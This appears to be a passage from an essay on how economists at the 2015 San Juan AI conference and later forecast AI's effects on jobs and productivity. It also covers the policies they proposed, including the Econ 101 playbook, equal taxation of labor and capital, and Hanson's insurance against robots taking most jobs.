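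Manyika also calculated how fast the economies of Nigeria and the 19 countries of the G20 could grow over the next 50 years. An economy's growth rate is roughly the growth in the number of workers plus the growth in output per worker, or productivity. Over the previous 50 years, employment in these countries grew by 1.7 percent a year and productivity by 1.8 percent, so GDP grew by 3.6 percent a year (the figures are rounded). Because populations are aging, Manyika expected employment to grow by only 0.3 percent a year and the number of employees to peak around 2050. If productivity kept growing at 1.8 percent, GDP growth would fall to 2.1 percent.

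Over 50 years, an economy grows almost sixfold at 3.6 percent a year but not quite threefold at 2.1 percent. Productivity would have to rise by 3.3 percent a year, nearly twice as fast as before, to keep growth at 3.6 percent. GDP per capita growth would fall less, from 2.1 to 1.7 percent a year, because slower population growth also means fewer people to share the output.

From this point of view, labor-saving machines are welcome because labor will be scarce. But the calculation assumes that machines won't put people out of work, since it uses each country's participation and unemployment rates from 2007 or 2012, whichever was better. Manyika estimated that as much as three quarters of the necessary productivity growth could come from catching up with existing best practice, and the rest from new technology.

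Another of his slides fits less well with a shortage of workers. In 1990, Detroit's three biggest companies had revenues of $250 billion and 1.2 million employees. In 2014, Silicon Valley's three biggest had almost the same revenues but only 137,000 employees. But the comparison leaves out suppliers. Apple is probably one of the three, and contractors such as Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, do much of the work behind its revenue. Osborne and Frey noted in 2013 that Foxconn alone had 1.2 million workers, though it was also investing in robots.

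### Agrawal on cheap prediction

Agrawal, one of the panelists, later developed a different way to determine which work people would keep. He, Gans and Goldfarb explained it in their introduction to a volume of papers from a September 2017 conference. They described recent AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which means using available information to fill in missing information. Cheaper prediction substitutes for human prediction but complements human judgment, which they defined as knowing how much each possible outcome is worth.

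If a bank earns $100 when a borrower repays a loan and loses $900 when the borrower defaults, it should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 90 percent. Estimating that chance is prediction, and software can do it. It takes judgment to decide that a default is nine times as bad as a repayment is good, especially if the bank also cares about its reputation or about the borrower. As predictions get better and cheaper, the bank can consider more loans, and good judgment about them becomes more valuable.

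Loan officers scored 0.98 in Osborne and Frey's ranking, and both accounts could be right about them. A bank can set the value of a default once and apply it to thousands of loans. Judgment then remains valuable, but a few managers can supply all of it. Judgment protects many jobs only where people must exercise it case by case.

Agrawal's argument also assumes that machines will not learn to judge. When Coelli and Borland objected to the label for accountants, they similarly relied on the view that AI would not take over the interpretation of information. But Agrawal and colleagues reported that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman ended the 2017 conference volume by predicting that computers would eventually be able to do nearly everything people can.

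### How the forecasts have fared

Osborne and Frey were right that machines would spread far beyond routine work, but their ranking of occupations has proved less accurate. Writers scored 0.038, developers of software applications 0.042 and mathematicians 0.047, yet AI systems now write prose, software and mathematical proofs. Osborne described creative jobs as "non-automatable" in his San Juan slides, which put 87 percent of creative jobs in the UK in the low-risk group and none in the high-risk group.

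Osborne and Frey had foreseen some of this. They wrote in the text of their 2013 paper that algorithms might soon do much of software engineers' work and would probably eventually write better programs than people. Their classifier could not take this prediction into account. Its data listed originality as a requirement for developers, and it had learned from the labels that jobs requiring originality were harder to automate.

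Persuasion was another of the nine measures, and they predicted machines would soon take over legal writing and truck driving but not persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This refutes the prediction about the skill, but not necessarily about every job that uses it. A doctor persuading a patient to take a medicine can draw on trust built in person over years. And telemarketers, whose whole job is persuasion, already had the highest score of all 702 occupations in 2013.

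Ten years after the paper, Frey and Osborne reconsidered the three human strengths in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They now thought that if people could do a task remotely, AI could potentially do it too. They still expected people to keep work that depends on meeting in person, truly original ideas, and physical work in unpredictable surroundings where mistakes have serious consequences. They also expected AI to make many jobs easier before it replaced anyone, so that less skilled people could compete for the work and lower the pay of those already doing it. They compared this to Uber, whose arrival in a city cut drivers' hourly earnings by about 10 percent.

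They underestimated the pace of progress. They wrote that the upper limit of the language models of the time "may not be too far from current models," and they expected the old bottlenecks to persist unless there were major breakthroughs. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 percent for its new model in November 2026.

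This supports what Frey and Osborne wrote about remote work, though even the best model still can't do most projects well enough. A client who can't tell good results from bad ones must pay someone who can. The index also leaves out work that people do in person or with their hands, where Osborne's third strength, manipulation, may still protect them.

The same index is a rough check on Manyika's estimate for 2025. That year, the best agent could complete hardly any freelance projects to a professional standard, so it seems unlikely that AI could do the knowledge work of more than 100 million people. The comparison is inexact because Manyika counted parts of jobs, and software can do many small tasks in projects it can't complete alone. If the 2026 result is a good guide, he may have been wrong about the date by only a few years.

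Neither these tests nor Osborne's scores measure lost jobs, and the payroll studies have found no widespread losses so far. Hanson had bet $1,200 at 12-to-1 odds that the labor share in the US would not fall below 40 percent by 2025. The share stayed well above that, but the threshold was so low that he would have lost only if the share had changed drastically. Manyika's growth projection covers 50 years, so it is too early to judge. The weak hiring of young people in exposed occupations would be surprising if labor were scarce everywhere, but an aging country can have too many applicants for office jobs and too few for jobs in nursing homes.

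## What policy the speakers drew from the evidence

All four sets of slides end with a call for some kind of action, but only McAfee's name particular policies. He wrote that large technological changes "have always called for policy interventions." He recommended the "Econ 101 playbook" of education, infrastructure, entrepreneurship, immigration and original research, which he called "clear, but … not being followed."

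That morning, Brynjolfsson had sounded more radical. He predicted that digital technologies would continue to accelerate while skills, organizations and institutions lagged behind, so "business as usual" would fail and people would have to "reinvent our economy and society." His slides don't describe what the new economy and society would look like. Manyika thought the Great Decoupling would need both old and new solutions. He wanted rules to keep up with technology, though he expected that to be hard, and he mentioned ten "enablers" of economic growth without listing them. On their last slide, Osborne and Frey gave a goal rather than a policy, writing that all must be able to share in the prosperity that new technologies promise.

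McAfee and Brynjolfsson disagreed less than these summaries suggest, because following the playbook would have been a change from business as usual if governments weren't already following it. In June 2015 both men and Manyika signed the *Open Letter on the Digital Economy*, published by MIT Technology Review. The signatories recommended McAfee's five policies plus trade. They also wanted to "start a conversation" about deeper changes to taxes, transfers and public investment, which they thought necessary in the longer term.

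### The Econ 101 playbook

McAfee gave his reasons for the five policies in *The Great Decoupling*, an interview with Bernstein and Raman (2015). The policies are meant to make people more productive or to make employers want to hire more of them. None gives money to people who can't find work, so the policies depend on human labor staying valuable.

McAfee wanted schools to teach what computers do badly, such as creativity, interpersonal skills and problem solving. This helps the people who learn these skills and can also narrow pay gaps by making the skills less scarce. But schools have to choose what to teach long before pupils use it. A child who started school at six in 2015 turns 18 in 2027 and may work until the 2070s. In the same interview, Brynjolfsson said that machines were already making progress in creativity, dexterity and reading emotions. If machines could do most work better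 and more cheaply than people, schools could not teach most pupils a skill that would earn them a living.

Better roads, airports and networks provide work for the people who build them and help other firms expand and hire. Workers would gain little from either effect if robots did the building and the expanding firms bought machines instead of hiring people. But people without jobs could still use a public road, which is in a small way capital that everyone owns.

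The case for entrepreneurship is that young, fast-growing companies create many of the new jobs. McAfee worried that most industries and regions had fewer new companies than three decades earlier. In Keynes's terms, start-ups speed up the discovery of new uses for labor, but they would stop doing so if founders could staff their companies with software. McAfee's argument for immigration has the same weakness, since it rested largely on talented immigrants starting companies that hire people.

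He wanted the government to pay for original research because companies concentrate on applied work. Federal research spending as a share of GDP had fallen by more than a third since 1980. Research would still make a country richer even if machines did most of the work. But it would not by itself give most people a share of the gains, and some of it would produce machines better able to replace them.

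The AI company Anthropic has since accepted that a related set of policies has a similar limit. The company's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) says that if AI becomes a general substitute for labor, retraining, job matching and help with moving "may fail to deliver a stable, full-employment equilibrium."

Even if machines replace far fewer workers than that, the playbook does not fit well with McAfee's own diagnosis, because promoting growth is not an obvious remedy if growth no longer reaches the typical family. The best defense of the playbook is probably that several of its five policies raise the demand for labor in particular, and that all of them could do some good even if his forecast about AI was wrong.

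### Research questions and grants

On economics, the conference itself produced mainly questions. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out a research agenda they drafted with input from the attendees. Its first short-term topic is "Optimizing AI's Economic Impact," almost the same as the session's title, but they don't say which questions came from the session.

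They asked when and in what order machines would take over various jobs, and how this would affect wages. They also asked which markets AI might disrupt, such as finance and insurance, and whether GDP per capita would still be a good measure of how well an automated economy served people.

They wanted research on a much wider range of policies than the playbook covered, including apprenticeships, infrastructure projects that need a lot of labor, the minimum wage, taxes, the safety net and a basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. They also asked what allows people to flourish without jobs. Many citizens of Qatar today, like aristocrats in antiquity, don't need to work, but unemployment often goes with unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation. If those links can't be broken, replacing lost wages would solve only part of the problem.

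In July, after the conference, Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced about $7 million for 37 research teams. At least two of the projects were about work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi was recommended for $69,000 for a project on AI and the future of work. The plan was to hold a one-day summit in Washington in 2017 to give policymakers a less alarmist account than the media did. A third project, Michael Wellman's study of automated trading, dealt with the risks of AI to the financial system.

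Michael Webb of Stanford proposed to work out the best path for taxes and subsidies during the transition to a fully automated economy. He started from a tension between supporting people who lose their jobs and rewarding those whose effort produces new technology. Suppose each worker in a group of 100 people earns 100 and each person without work receives 30. If 10 people are out of work, a tax of about 3 percent on the other 90 covers the cost. If 60 are out of work, the remaining 40 must pay 45 percent. Webb feared that such taxes would discourage the people on whom further progress depended. The problem is smaller if the government can also tax income from the machines, but that may discourage investment in them.

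### Asilomar, 2017

The economics session at the institute's next conference, in January 2017, addressed a broader question than the San Juan session had. According to Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, the question was how to increase prosperity through automation "without leaving people lacking income or purpose."

Most of the economists at the conference thought technological unemployment had already begun. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, wondered whether they were a biased sample, so he checked a survey of prominent economists. He was surprised to find that those surveyed, though uncertain, leaned the same way.

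Alexander also found "all these top economists" very enthusiastic about teaching unemployed truck drivers to code. He doubted that this would work for many people, because so many pupils fail high school algebra, though he mentioned a program that had turned Kentucky coal miners into web developers. Neither he nor the economists seem to have considered that software might soon write code itself. Their advice shows the risk of basing education policy on a guess about which tasks will be hard to automate.

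McAfee now proposed education reform, lighter regulation and a larger Earned Income Tax Credit, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Latest on Tech, Jobs, and Wages from Andrew McAfee* (2017). The credit is a US payment that tops up the earnings of low-paid workers. Nothing in his San Juan playbook gave workers money directly. If the credit adds 40 cents to each dollar earned, a $10-an-hour job brings in $14, so people can afford to take jobs that machines have made less valuable. The main objection is that people with no earnings get nothing, so the credit addresses low pay, which was most of what the Great Decoupling had shown, but not mass joblessness. Employers may also keep part of the benefit by offering lower wages.

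In *AI and the Economy* (2017), Brynjolfsson repeated his 2015 warning about business as usual almost word for word and added a list of 17 policy areas, including basic income, the minimum wage, wealth taxes, competition policy and "distributed capital (robot) ownership." He called them "design parameters," so the list covers what he thought governments could adjust rather than what he recommended.

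### Brynjolfsson and the Turing Trap

He became more specific later. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) recommended most of the playbook again, along with fewer restrictions on changing jobs and equal taxation of labor and capital. The tax proposal is central to *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022), whose title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can imitate a person. Brynjolfsson argued that researchers, managers and governments all have too much incentive to build machines that replace people, and too little to build ones that help people do new things. Copying a human ability is a convenient goal for researchers because they know it is achievable, and managers often find it easier to cut labor costs than to find new markets.

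Governments add to the problem by taxing labor more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37 percent on wages but 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Suppose a worker will do a job for $40,000 after tax, and a machine can do it for $45,000. Without taxes, the employer hires the worker. If taxes raise the worker's cost to $50,000 and leave the machine's unchanged, the employer buys the machine, even though it is the more expensive way to do the job. Brynjolfsson wanted to tax labor and capital equally or even to favor wages, for example by expanding the Earned Income Tax Credit. He also wanted public support for training, because a company that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor.

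Brynjolfsson warned that if companies automate as they like and the gains are to be shared afterward, workers whom nobody needs will have little power to insist on their share. He compared this to free trade. Economists had proposed compensating the people who lost from it, but the winners gained power and then, as he put it, "reneged."

The main objection came from another member of the San Juan panel. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argued that automating one person's task often makes another person more productive. For example, navigation software made the knowledge London cab drivers had spent years learning less valuable, but it also let many people without that knowledge drive for a living. In their view, the effect on inequality depends more on whose tasks machines take over than on whether machines automate tasks at all.

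Brynjolfsson had already conceded part of this. He wrote that officials are unlikely to know beforehand which technologies will help people and which will replace them, since most do some of both, which is why he preferred broad tax incentives to rules about particular technologies. The objection therefore weakens his advice to researchers more than his advice on taxes. A different difficulty with his tax proposal is that it contradicts a classic result in economics that capital should be taxed less than labor, as he acknowledged in a note.

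The New York Times reported in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Us or Empower Us* (2025) that Brynjolfsson was still warning of the trap at the economists' annual meeting in San Francisco. According to Brookings, proposals now under discussion in the US include tax changes to avoid speeding up automation, taxes on companies' use of AI, and public funds that would give everyone a stake in the profits.

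### Hanson's insurance

Hanson wanted workers to insure themselves. He explained how in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, a post on his blog, and raised the idea again in January 2026. The first step is to define the insured event precisely, and he suggested a fall in labor force participation (the share of adults who have or want a job) from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in less than ten years, before a set date.

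The next step is to split each share of a broad investment fund into two assets. One becomes the share if a given event happens, such as robots taking most jobs, and the other becomes the share if it doesn't. If a share costs $100 and the first asset sells for $5, the second should sell for $95, because together they are always worth one share. A worker who pays $5 owns $100 of investments at today's prices if robots take most jobs. An investor who pays $95 gets the share if they don't, and earns a higher return than from buying the fund directly. No insurance company has to find the money after a disaster, because the fund already holds it. The prices would also show how likely investors think the event is.

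Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 percent annual risk would cost about $300 a year. This seems to cover only one year of lost pay. Someone who needed twenty years' pay would have to insure $600,000, at about $6,000 a year, unless investment returns rose enough that a smaller sum would do. Many low-paid workers could not afford this, though Hanson suggested that tech companies could buy the assets for their employees and cities for their citizens. Under his definition, the insurance would also pay nothing if participation fell from 60 to 30 percent, even though half of the workforce would be gone.

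The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that if mass unemployment changes society for the worse, insured people suffer too. Hanson replied that the more people have insurance, the less society will worsen. That is reasonable if most people are covered, but Brynjolfsson's worry about power also applies, because the insurance has value only if those who hold power afterward respect the workers' property.

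### Forecasts and views of government

Manyika differed from the others mainly in forecasting a shortage of workers that only faster productivity growth could offset. On a later Future of Life Institute podcast, *James Manyika on Global Economic and Technological Trends*, he opposed any incentives that would slow innovation, because people would then be "fighting over a diminishing economic pie." He proposed letting companies write off investment in workers' skills to the same extent as investment in equipment and research, a policy that someone who expected machines to make most skills worthless would have little reason to support.

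Hanson and Brynjolfsson disagreed mostly about government. Hanson thought investors saw the loss of most jobs as remote, but he argued that insurance was wise whatever the odds, since it is cheaper when the risk is smaller. His preference for private contracts over taxes therefore doesn't follow from his forecast. He distrusted plans to tax some residents of a region to support others, because the whole region might become poor at once. Brynjolfsson trusted governments to change the tax system but not to choose technologies. McAfee wanted governments to spend more on schools, roads and research, and by 2017 he also wanted them to regulate less.

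McAfee and Brynjolfsson largely shared a forecast, and their later proposals overlap. Osborne's slide is compatible with almost any view of government. In a 2016 Robohub interview, *Automation and Employment with Michael Osborne*, he discussed both better education and ways to spread the wealth that technology creates. He had predicted in San Juan that skilled work would stay safe from automation, which would make education the natural remedy. Spreading wealth matters more if that prediction is wrong.

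Governments can also look for policies that make sense under several forecasts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommended collecting better data and testing applied training and wage insurance. Wage insurance typically covers part of the pay gap when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, so it could help a bookkeeper who ends up working in a shop but not one who finds no work.
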